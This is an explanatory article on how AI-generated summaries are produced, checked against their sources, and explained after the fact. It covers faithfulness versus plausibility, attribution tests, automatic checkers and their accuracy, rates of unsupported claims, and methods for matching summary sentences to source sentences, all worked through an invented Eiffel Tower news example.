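# Post Hoc Explanations of AI-Generated Summaries

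## How an AI summary is written and what a post hoc explanation of it is

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn one or more documents into a shorter text that keeps their main points. The first systems date from the 1950s. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) divides the history since then into four stages, from word statistics through two generations of neural networks to the present one, in which a large language model reads a document and writes the summary on request. A post hoc explanation of such a summary is an account that someone produces after the summary is written, using a method that had no part in writing it. The most familiar kind sets each summary sentence beside the source passages that resemble it. Other methods involve deleting passages from the source to see what changes, scoring the source's words using numbers from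 inside the model, or asking the model where a sentence came from.

A small invented case gives these methods something to explain. The source is a news item of four sentences:

- (S1) The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, will close its top floor on 3 March for repairs.
- (S2) The operator expects the work to take six weeks.
- (S3) Unions say the inspection had been postponed twice.
- (S4) Tickets already sold will be refunded.

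A language model summarises it in two:

- (A) The top floor of the Eiffel Tower, built in 1889, will close for six weeks.
- (B) Visitors to the Paris landmark will get refunds.

A reader may want to know whether the source supports A and B, and how the model came to write them. The reader can investigate the first question by comparing the summary with the source, where the word "Paris" never appears. The second question is about a computation inside the model, and different computations may produce the same text.

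### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it takes in everything so far (the instruction, the source and whatever part of the summary already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one: either the likeliest token or a random draw that follows the probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output as

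$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, which for a summary includes the source. The summary y has T tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. For example, suppose that at the start of sentence B, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "Visitors to the", and then gives "landmark" a probability of 0.5 after "Paris". The two words together then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the model had drawn "tower" instead of "Paris", "landmark" would have had almost no chance of coming next, even though the source was the same.

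Each token of a summary is an output when the model writes it and an input for every token after it. Nguyen measured the influence of these earlier tokens with a method that divides each token's score among the inputs that led to it. Across 120 short factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system's standing instructions and to formatting tokens. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so these percentages do not apply to summaries of long documents. Tracing a word to its sources is still difficult in a summary, because the word may depend heavily on the word before it, which in turn depends on earlier inputs.

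A model that writes one token at a time can still plan further ahead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal state of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the model already represented "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. The finding does not hold for every model. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. When they replaced its internal state at that point with one from a different poem, up to 63% of its lines switched to that poem's rhyme. The same replacement had almost no effect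 in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. A rhyme is an unusually strict constraint, so these results may not carry over to summaries. Still, a model may have settled on refunds before it wrote "Visitors", and a reader could not tell from the sentence.

The formula describes models that write from left to right. Nguyen points out that diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over several rounds and have no next token in this sense.

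### What training left in the model

The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, which the formula leaves implicit. These are numbers that training fixed before the model received the source. The information a model can produce from its parameters without an input document is its parametric memory.

A model can remember a famous text well enough to summarise it without the source. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classic books in two ways: from the title and author only, and from the full text with an instruction to ignore anything the model already knew. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book. A model then judged which summary was more complete in all 25 pairings, giving a score from −25 (always the full-text summary) to 25 (always the summary from memory). On average,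 the full-text summaries were judged more complete for both models, but Gemini scored between 19 and 25 for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. Part of the reason is that some of its full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. The scores also don't measure whether the summaries were accurate.

A news item is a different case because a model cannot recall a closure that its training data did not report. Its parameters can still encode that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and dates from 1889, and an instruction to use only the text does not change those parameters.

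How much a summariser relies on the article and how much on its training varies from word to word. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) compared the token predictions of BART, a summariser of that period, with those of two versions that had no article to read. One was the same summariser without its input, and the other was the general language model from which it came. They used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For 69.6% of tokens, neither version came close to the full model's prediction, so the article mattered. For 17.6%, both versions agreed with the full model. Nearly half of these tokens were prepositions and determiners, but some were names. For example, after "Sadiq", the model could predict "Khan" with little help from the article. A further 2.1% reflected patterns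 in the summariser's own training set, such as the phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of XSum's summaries.

BART is small and old compared with current models, and its percentages are out of date. Xu and Durrett's caution about the method still applies. If a version of the model without the article reproduces a word, the article was not necessary for that word, but the full model may still have used it.

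Nor does a statement's absence from the source prove that it came from the model's memory. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models sentences from Wikipedia and asked for an account of the topic. They split the answers into single facts and ran an entailment check on each, testing whether the supplied sentences established it. Even with the longest texts, around 30% of the content in most models' English answers failed the check, and around 45% in two reasoning models. The share that failed tended to rise towards the end of an answer. Tao and colleagues label this content "parametric knowledge", but they stress that the label describes only behaviour and covers memorised facts, generalisations and fresh inferences. It would also cover "Paris" in sentence B, where memory is by far the most likely explanation but still has to be tested.

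### Extractive and abstractive summaries

Some kinds of summariser leave more to explain than others. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a labelling task, in which the program marks each sentence in the document 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The labels 1, 0, 0, 1 would reduce the news item to S1 and S4, word for word. It would be clear where those sentences came from, but it might still be unclear why the program preferred them to S2 and S3.

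An abstractive summariser writes new text token by token. It can merge S1 and S2 into one sentence, as A does, and use words that are not in the source. A and B are both abstractive.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measured the share of a summary's words that also occur in its source, using 100 news articles and four older models. For two BART models the share was about 97%. Katwe and colleagues class them as extractive because the share is so high, although the models generate every token. For Pegasus, a model trained for one-sentence summaries, the share was 68% on one set of articles and 75% on the other. By the same measure, 13 of the 15 words in sentence A occur in the news item, compared with only 3 of the 8 in sentence B. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) treats the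 two kinds as the ends of a range, with five operating points that give users different guarantees.

A high count does not make the model's process extractive. A sentence-copying program is designed to take S4 from the source, but when a language model outputs the same words, the match alone does not establish why the model produced them.

### Explanations made afterwards and steps on view

Some developers build summarisers that leave part of the process visible. *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018) describes an early one that selects content in one step and writes the summary in the next. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system from 2023 for analysts who must have a source for everything they report. A program called occams extracts the most important sentences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to add nothing, rewrites them as a readable paragraph.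 Anyone can inspect the extract. If it contained only S1 and S4, the user would know that GPT-3.5 Turbo never received S2.

That is real knowledge of the process, obtained without a post hoc method, but it does not cover the second step. The rewriting model works token by token and draws on its own parametric memory, so it could add "Paris" to the paragraph despite its instructions. When a single model writes a summary in one go, there is no extract to inspect, so every explanation of its sentences has to be produced afterwards or come from the model's own report.

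A visible component can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as a post hoc explanation. Their example is attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

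### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish between plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a tool links sentence B to S4 because both concern refunds. The link is plausible because most readers would accept it, but it is faithful only if S4 in fact led the model to write B.

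A model's explanation of its output can differ completely from the process that produced it. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add, but researchers found that the model had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit.

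So asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights would have anything to do with the model's reasoning. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. A link from B to S4 can help a reader check B even if it is a poor guide to how the model produced B. The danger is that the reader will mistake the link for a good guide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and believes that this was the model's reasoning.

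No direct test of faithfulness exists, because nobody can read off the model's process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. One common assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is doubtful for a sentence like A that needs both S1 and S2. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would ever prove strictly faithful, and proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem, since the results of different tests vary across tasks and models.

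The word "faithful" has a second use, which causes confusion. In research on summarisation, it usually describes a summary that adds nothing to its source and distorts nothing in it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They call a departure from the source intrinsic if it garbles the document's content and extrinsic if it adds something the document does not contain. One of their articles concerns the London mayoral election and never gives the year, but one model's summary added "2016". The year was correct, but the addition was unfaithful in this sense because it was not in the article. "Paris" is the same type of addition. It is clearer to call a summary supported or unsupported, and to keep "faithful" for explanations and citations.

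*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then cited a document that matched it. The output is identical in both cases. The same problem arises with the date in sentence A, because S1 gives 1889 and so, almost certainly, did many of the texts in the model's training data. Finding the date in S1 shows that the source supports it, but not that the model took it from there.

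## Whether the source supports the summary

A reader can confirm the date in sentence A using only the summary and the source. But two careful readers could disagree about whether the news item supports "will close for six weeks", so researchers who count unsupported statements need an exact definition of support and a fixed procedure for applying it.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support with a test. A statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a set of source passages P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". For a summary, P is the document that the model summarised. The time matters because "the top floor is closed" would pass the test if stated on 4 March but fail if stated on 2 March.

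Some sentences need rewriting before the test because their meaning depends on the text around them. For example, readers need sentence A to know that "the Paris landmark" in sentence B is the Eiffel Tower. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense by itself. For B, this would be "Visitors to the Eiffel Tower, which is in Paris, will get refunds." A sentence too unclear to paraphrase fails without being checked against the source.

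The hearer may draw inferences from the source. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, and the statement gives his age at its release. The hearer only has to subtract. In another, the source gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The hearer must add the times and also know that those three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in what they know.

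To reduce such differences, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each text. The annotators first read the text without the source and said whether they understood it, since people who can see the source tend to fill gaps in an unclear sentence without noticing. They then read the source and failed the whole text if any part of it was misleadingly worded, left out context or changed a detail even slightly.

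The definition does not require the source to be true. If the news item gave the wrong closing date, a summary that repeated it would pass. The definition also does not refer to the model or to where it got its content, so the verdicts would be the same if a journalist had written A and B. If a sentence passes, the reader can repeat it on the authority of the source. A summary can pass without being good, however. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that copied the entire article would technically avoid every unsupported statement.

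### From a summary to a verdict

To check a whole summary, a person or program usually splits it into claims. For each claim, the checker looks for relevant source passages and decides whether they establish the claim. The checker then combines the results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split texts into claims. They instructed it to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, and drop headings and repetitions. Two people then reviewed the results for 100 texts. They found that only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 facts, with at least one missing from 62 of the texts. Later steps can't check a fact the model missed, so a clean result covers only the claims it listed.

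By the same rules, sentences A and B contain five claims:

| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| The top floor of the Eiffel Tower will close. | S1 | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower was built in 1889. | S1 | Supported, if "built" means "completed" |
| The closure will last six weeks. | S1 and S2 | Unsupported: the operator only expects the work to take that long |
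| Visitors to the Eiffel Tower will get refunds. | S4 | Unsupported: S4 covers only tickets already sold |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | None | Unsupported, though true |

When the source is four sentences long, the checker can read all of it for every claim. With a long source, it has to search for the relevant passages and may miss them. The claim about six weeks needs S1 for the closure and S2 for the duration, so a program that compares the claim with one source sentence at a time won't find a sentence that supports all of it. Some early checkers worked this way. Tamber and colleagues describe one, SummaC, which scores pairs of sentences, and a later checker, AlignScore, which compares larger chunks of text.

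The third step is the entailment check. Some programs use a small model trained for the purpose, and others use a general language model. The check may return yes or no, a score, or one of several labels. Xu and colleagues used five labels, for cited pages that state the claim clearly, support it only in vaguer terms, conflict with each other about it, contradict it, or don't mention it.

The six-week claim fails because the summary dropped the word "expects". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a prompt for checking summaries of financial texts, and its list of ten error types includes omitting a qualifier so that a tentative claim becomes definite. Also, S2 gives only the length of the work, and the floor could stay closed after the work ends. The refund claim is an over-generalisation, which is also on the list. Someone who buys a ticket after the announcement is a visitor, but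 the promise in S4 does not cover them.

A checker that can use only the source would reject "Paris", but one that can also use an atlas would accept it. This choice of evidence can change a study's outcome. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human-written and model-written summaries using four automatic checkers that draw on outside knowledge. The human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Some earlier studies had found the opposite, but they typically accepted only the source as evidence, so correct background added by a human writer counted as an error. On one collection, SciNews, human summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, and their scores recovered when outside knowledge was allowed.

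The last step is to combine the verdicts. The example fails under the strict rule of Rashkin and colleagues, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary. A checker could also report that the source supports two of the five claims. Human judgements need combining too, and two widely used collections of labelled summaries do it differently. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of three experts accept it, and a summary passes if all its sentences do. In SummEval, a summary passes only if all three experts give it full marks for consistency. One doubtful expert can therefore fail a summary in SummEval but not in QAGS-C, so the two collections' rates of unsupported summaries are not directly comparable.

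### Errors that annotators dispute

Labeling text only "supported" or "unsupported" puts the missing "expects" in the same class as an invented fact. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used finer categories in *FaithBench*. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked every doubtful stretch of text in summaries that ten language models had written of the same short passages. They sorted the marked stretches into questionable, benign and unwanted errors. They divided the unwanted errors into intrinsic and extrinsic, much as Maynez and colleagues had, except that an addition counted as extrinsic only if it was also untrue.

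An error is questionable if people disagree about whether it is an error. The six-week claim is a likely example, since many readers would take any announced duration to be an estimate. Readers in such a case already agree on what the passage says but disagree about how much a summary may simplify it, so more evidence about the passage would not settle the question.

A benign error adds something that is not in the passage but that a reader would accept because it is true or follows from common sense. "Paris" is a clear example. To use this label, annotators have to notice that the fact is missing from the passage and also know that fact, and they often lack such knowledge in specialised subjects. In a trial run, many sports passages required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators did not have, so Bao and colleagues removed such passages.

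Intrinsic errors seem easier to identify once the reader has found the relevant source sentence. If the summary gave the closing date as 13 March, anyone who found S1 could see the contradiction. Finding the right sentence can be hard in a longer text, because the summary may share few words with it. The annotators had a tool that highlighted passage sentences close in meaning to the words they had selected. Some passages also contradicted themselves, so a summary could agree with one sentence and conflict with another.

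Suppose instead that the summary said the repairs would cost two million euros. To call this extrinsic, an annotator must establish that the passage neither states nor implies the figure and that the figure is false. An annotator who cannot find the real cost has no firm basis for choosing between "benign" and "unwanted".

The annotators worked separately before discussing their differences. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before discussion, alpha was as low as 0 for some batches. Afterwards it was 0.75 for the summaries at the two extremes, fully supported and unwanted, but 0.58 when questionable summaries counted as a separate class.

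The models' ranking also depended on which categories of error were counted. Bao and colleagues had picked these summaries for their difficulty, and 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained an unwanted error, the fourth-lowest share of the ten models. Counting questionable and benign errors too raised its share to 84% and moved it to seventh place. A model that often adds true background will do badly under a source-only standard, even if few readers would complain.

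### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Bao and colleagues also ran 12 automatic checkers on the FaithBench summaries and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported summaries that a checker passes and the share of unsupported ones that it flags. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The summaries came from passages on which five popular checkers had often disagreed, so the scores reflect hard cases, and those five checkers were at a particular disadvantage.

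Checkers perform better on more ordinary material. Tamber and colleagues tested them on FaithBench and three other collections of summaries with human labels. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 85% on the other three. On FaithBench, the best ready-made checker, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%, even though they had made the test easier by leaving out the questionable and benign cases.

They also found that splitting a summary into claims does not always help. Averaged over the four collections, a small checker called MiniCheck-RoBERTa scored 68.8% when judging claims one by one and 62.5% when judging whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, scoring 77.4% compared with 73.0% on claims. The prompts differed between the two conditions, so splitting may not account for all of the gap. Still, a large model can evidently check a whole summary against its source, and splitting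 may remove useful context.

Tamber and colleagues then built a checker that learns from human decisions, called FaithJudge. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. To judge one of them, FaithJudge gives a language model the other nine, together with the errors that people marked in them, the label of each error and the source passages it relates to. With o3-mini as the model, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 supported ones:

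$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{322}{396} + \frac{176}{203}\right) = 0.84$$

That is 15 points better than the same model scored without the examples. It still missed almost one in five of the summaries with unwanted errors, and it could not reliably recognise benign ones. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a possible answer, FaithJudge used it for only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign and labelled 51 as fully supported. The method also needs people to have annotated other summaries of the same article, so it suits a company that compares many models on a fixed set of articles but doesn't help a reader with a new article and one summary.

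Many tests of checkers use answers to questions instead of summaries, so their results may overstate how well checkers work on summaries. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, planted single errors in correct answers and in correct summaries of conversations, in four languages, and asked models to identify the type of error. The models did consistently better on the answers. In both cases they were shown the correct version beside the altered one, which made the task easier than checking a summary against a full conversation.

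All these scores treat the human labels as correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and the 1,600 in SummEval, giving a reason for each verdict and quoting any unsupported words. The models disagreed with each other or with the human label on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers separately re-judged all 41 and the first 100 of the 242, then discussed their differences. They agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

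Where both models had contradicted the original label, the two researchers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. They agreed with the models on all 34 SummEval summaries that the original experts had passed and both models had flagged. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, about 4 and 2 points, and rest partly on the assumption that the 142 unexamined cases would have turned out like the first 100.

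These results are good evidence that experts miss unsupported details, but they probably overstate the models' accuracy. The two researchers could see the models' verdicts and reasons as they worked, and a well-argued reason may have persuaded them where a fresh reading would not. When they could not agree, the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes that decided the label. Nobody re-examined the summaries on which the models and the original experts had agreed, so any mistake they all made is still in the data. Still, the researchers did not always accept the models' verdicts. They sided with GPT-5 Mini on only one of the 12 QAGS-C summaries on which it alone had disagreed.

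A program's verdict is therefore useful evidence when a summary clearly contradicts its source or invents something, though programs miss some of these errors too. People disagree about whether a dropped "expects" or an added "Paris" is an error, so a reader who cares about the point has to check the source passage.

### How often summaries contain unsupported content

Published rates of unsupported content vary widely with the models, the texts, the checker and the unit of counting. Vectara keeps a public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain such content. The company sells tools for searching documents and employs many of the researchers behind FaithBench and FaithJudge. The current ranking uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage and to draw no inferences.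 It then scores every summary between 0 and 1 with its own checker, HHEM, and counts those below 0.5 as unsupported.

When this version launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Newer models have since replaced these. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. Surprisingly, a small, cheap model beat the most capable ones, though some of the difference may come from how HHEM scores different styles of summary. Tamber and colleagues found that an open version of HHEM averaged only about 66% balanced accuracy on whole summaries. Vectara uses a commercial version, which may do better, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one model summarizes more faithfully than another.

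The largest recent count covers Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results and summarise several web pages, citing them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, a news article on the study by Xu and colleagues, that "one out of every nine" factual claims in the overviews is unverified. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 produced an overview. They extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews they could check and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

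The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0% of all claims. For example, one overview named a Coachella ticket seller that appeared in none of its sources. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, such as the statement that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

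The true rate of unsupported claims could be much lower. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. Many of the claims they counted as unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some web pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. On climate topics, 48% of claims were counted as supported, compared with 95% on health, mainly because the climate searches included many weather forecasts.

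A stricter definition of support would raise the rate of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in vague terms, which was true of another 4.4% of claims. In their example, an overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the source that mentioned this time was describing the 2025 ceremony. That claim fails the "according to" test. If all the vague cases failed it too, the rate would be about 15%.

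The checking program seems to have added little error. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with only two, both of which were too generous. However, they worked from the references that the program had matched to each claim, so they may not have noticed support that it had missed elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of a cited site and whether its page supported the overview's claims. Even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect many overviews, because each overview makes many claims. The average overview contained 13 claims, and the cited pages supported every claim in only 42% of overviews.

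## Which source sentences a summary sentence matches

An entailment check needs passages to compare with each claim, and a reader checking a summary by hand needs to know where in the source to look. Many tools help by highlighting the source sentences that most resemble the summary sentence. This resemblance in wording or meaning is called correspondence.

A source sentence can match a summary sentence without supporting it. Suppose a summary of the news item said "The Eiffel Tower will not close its top floor on 3 March." Every word except "not" occurs in S1, yet S1 contradicts the sentence. Conversely, S1 supports "The monument dates from the nineteenth century", although the two share no important words.

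### Matching by shared words

The simplest method counts shared words. Without common words such as "the" and "for", sentence A has nine words: top, floor, Eiffel, Tower, built, 1889, close, six and weeks. S1 contains six of them, S2 contains two, and S3 and S4 contain none. A tool that highlights only the best match would show S1, which contains nothing about six weeks.

A is an example of sentence fusion, in which one summary sentence merges content from two or more source sentences. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) used a procedure that can match one summary sentence to several source sentences. It picks the source sentence with the highest ROUGE score, a measure of overlap based on shared words and word sequences. It then removes the shared words from the summary sentence and looks for the best match to what remains,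 stopping when no source sentence shares at least two content words with the remainder. For A, it would pick S1 first, leaving "built", "six" and "weeks". It would then pick S2, which contains two of these words.

The procedure finds no match for sentence B. B contains "refunds" and S4 contains "refunded", and even a program that treats these as the same word would find only one content word in common. If the program counted every word, it would rank S4, the one relevant sentence, below S1 and S2. S1 and S2 each share two words with B, such as "the" and "will", while S4 shares only "will".

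### Matching by sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their directions matter. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

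Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without simple meanings, but two invented numbers are enough to illustrate how sentence A matches the source. The first number represents content about the tower's closure, and the second represents content about duration. If A is (4, 3), S1 is (5, 0) and S2 is (0, 5), then A's similarity to S1 is 20/25 = 0.8 and its similarity to S2 is 15/25 = 0.6. If S1 and S2 together had the embedding (5, 5), their similarity to A would be 0.99, but a program that scores source sentences one at a time would not find this match.

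Embeddings can also link B to S4, because both concern refunds, but they often miss small differences that change or reverse a statement. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. That is only one example, but Cao also tested ten models on a large collection of sentence pairs. Even among the pairs that people rated closest in meaning, the negated sentence scored higher than the paraphrase about 23% of the time.

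Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models had to find the text with the right numerical details. They averaged 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, described in *Focus On Facts* (2026), an embedding model had to choose between a rewrite that kept a text's facts and a near-copy that changed one. It placed the accurate rewrite closer to the original in only 0.42% of cases, and in 29% after training to correct the problem. A summary that gave the closing date as 13 March could therefore match S1 very well.

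### When a sentence merges several sources

*The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) describes a collection of multi-document summaries in which people matched each summary sentence to an average of 2.7 separate statements in the sources. Some of these statements repeated each other, and others supplied different information, as S1 and S2 do for A.

Lebanoff and colleagues tested how well their word-matching procedure handled fusion. Crowd workers judged 600 summary sentences, 500 from five systems of the time and 100 written by people, each shown with the two source sentences the procedure had picked. The picked sentences covered the summary sentence's content 94% of the time when it joined two pieces of similar length, but 27% of the time for more complex merges.

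The complex merges also most needed checking, since the workers judged that the source supported only 25% of them, compared with 83% of the simple joins. Lebanoff and colleagues note that wrongly highlighted sentences may have misled the workers, which could explain some of the gap.

A word produced by fusion may not appear anywhere in the source. Xu and Durrett gave BART single sentences from an article, and then pairs, and measured how likely it was to produce the next word of its summary. One summary, about a mountain biker, named the "UCI" World Cup, although "UCI" was not in the article text given to BART. No single sentence gave the word a probability above 0.16, but two together gave it 0.71. Matching by shared words could not have found that pair. A pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any single sentence in 6.0% of cases on XSum and 16.7% on CNN/DailyMail,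 a collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. However, most of the cases they inspected involved choosing what to write about at the start of a summary, so these figures do not measure how often fusion in the ordinary sense occurs.

### Testing the methods against human labels

Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) made an early direct comparison of matching methods in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*. They built a test collection, SourceSum, from 2,000 article-summary pairs in XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Some summaries came with the articles, and the PEGASUS model generated the others.

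Expert annotators read each summary and its article, then labelled every sentence in the article. A sentence counted as a source if it "would be valuable in writing the summary", and as a non-source if someone could write the summary without it. The annotators then said whether they could write the whole summary from the source sentences alone. Suhara and Alikaniotis discarded the summary-article pairs for which they could not, leaving 1,211. This removed more than half of the XSum summaries, including most of those that came with the articles, so the collection leaves out many summaries with content that a matching tool could not find in the source.

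The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. In a pilot with three labels (essential, related and unrelated), alpha was only 0.44. On average they marked 3.1 source sentences for each PEGASUS summary from XSum, and 1.7 for each summary sentence from CNN/DailyMail. The XSum summaries were also much more abstractive, with 24% of their words absent from the article, compared with 3% for CNN/DailyMail.

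Suhara and Alikaniotis compared three kinds of method. Text similarity uses only the source and the summary. Cross-attention uses the weights that connect each summary token to the source tokens inside PEGASUS. The third method, perplexity gain, measures how much less likely the summary becomes when a source sentence is removed. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that the model gives each token, using a geometric average:

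$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

The gain for a sentence s is the perplexity of the summary without s in the source, minus its perplexity with the full source:

$$\mathrm{gain}(s) = \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x_{\setminus s}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$$

For example, if a model gave every token of sentence A a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. If deleting S2 lowered each probability to 0.25, the perplexity would rise to 4, and S2 would have a gain of 2. Calculating this requires access to the model's token probabilities.

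The results below are for summaries written by PEGASUS. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks all source sentences above all the others.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (shared words) | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore (word embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SimCSE (sentence embeddings) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Cross-attention | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity gain | 0.78 | 0.81 |
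| LexRank (ignores the summary) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Similarity did best on CNN/DailyMail, where PEGASUS mostly copied from the article, and perplexity gain did best on XSum. Cross-attention did worse than LexRank, which simply favours sentences that resemble the rest of the article. The XSum results come from only 119 summaries.

One XSum summary reported that the Nigg Energy Park in Ross-shire had won a contract to assemble offshore wind turbines. The annotators marked two source sentences, one about the site's owner securing the work and one about the contract's benefits for the energy park. Perplexity gain ranked those two highest. ROUGE and BERTScore both ranked highest a sentence about the contract boosting the economy in Ross-shire, which shares several prominent words with the summary but omits who won the contract.

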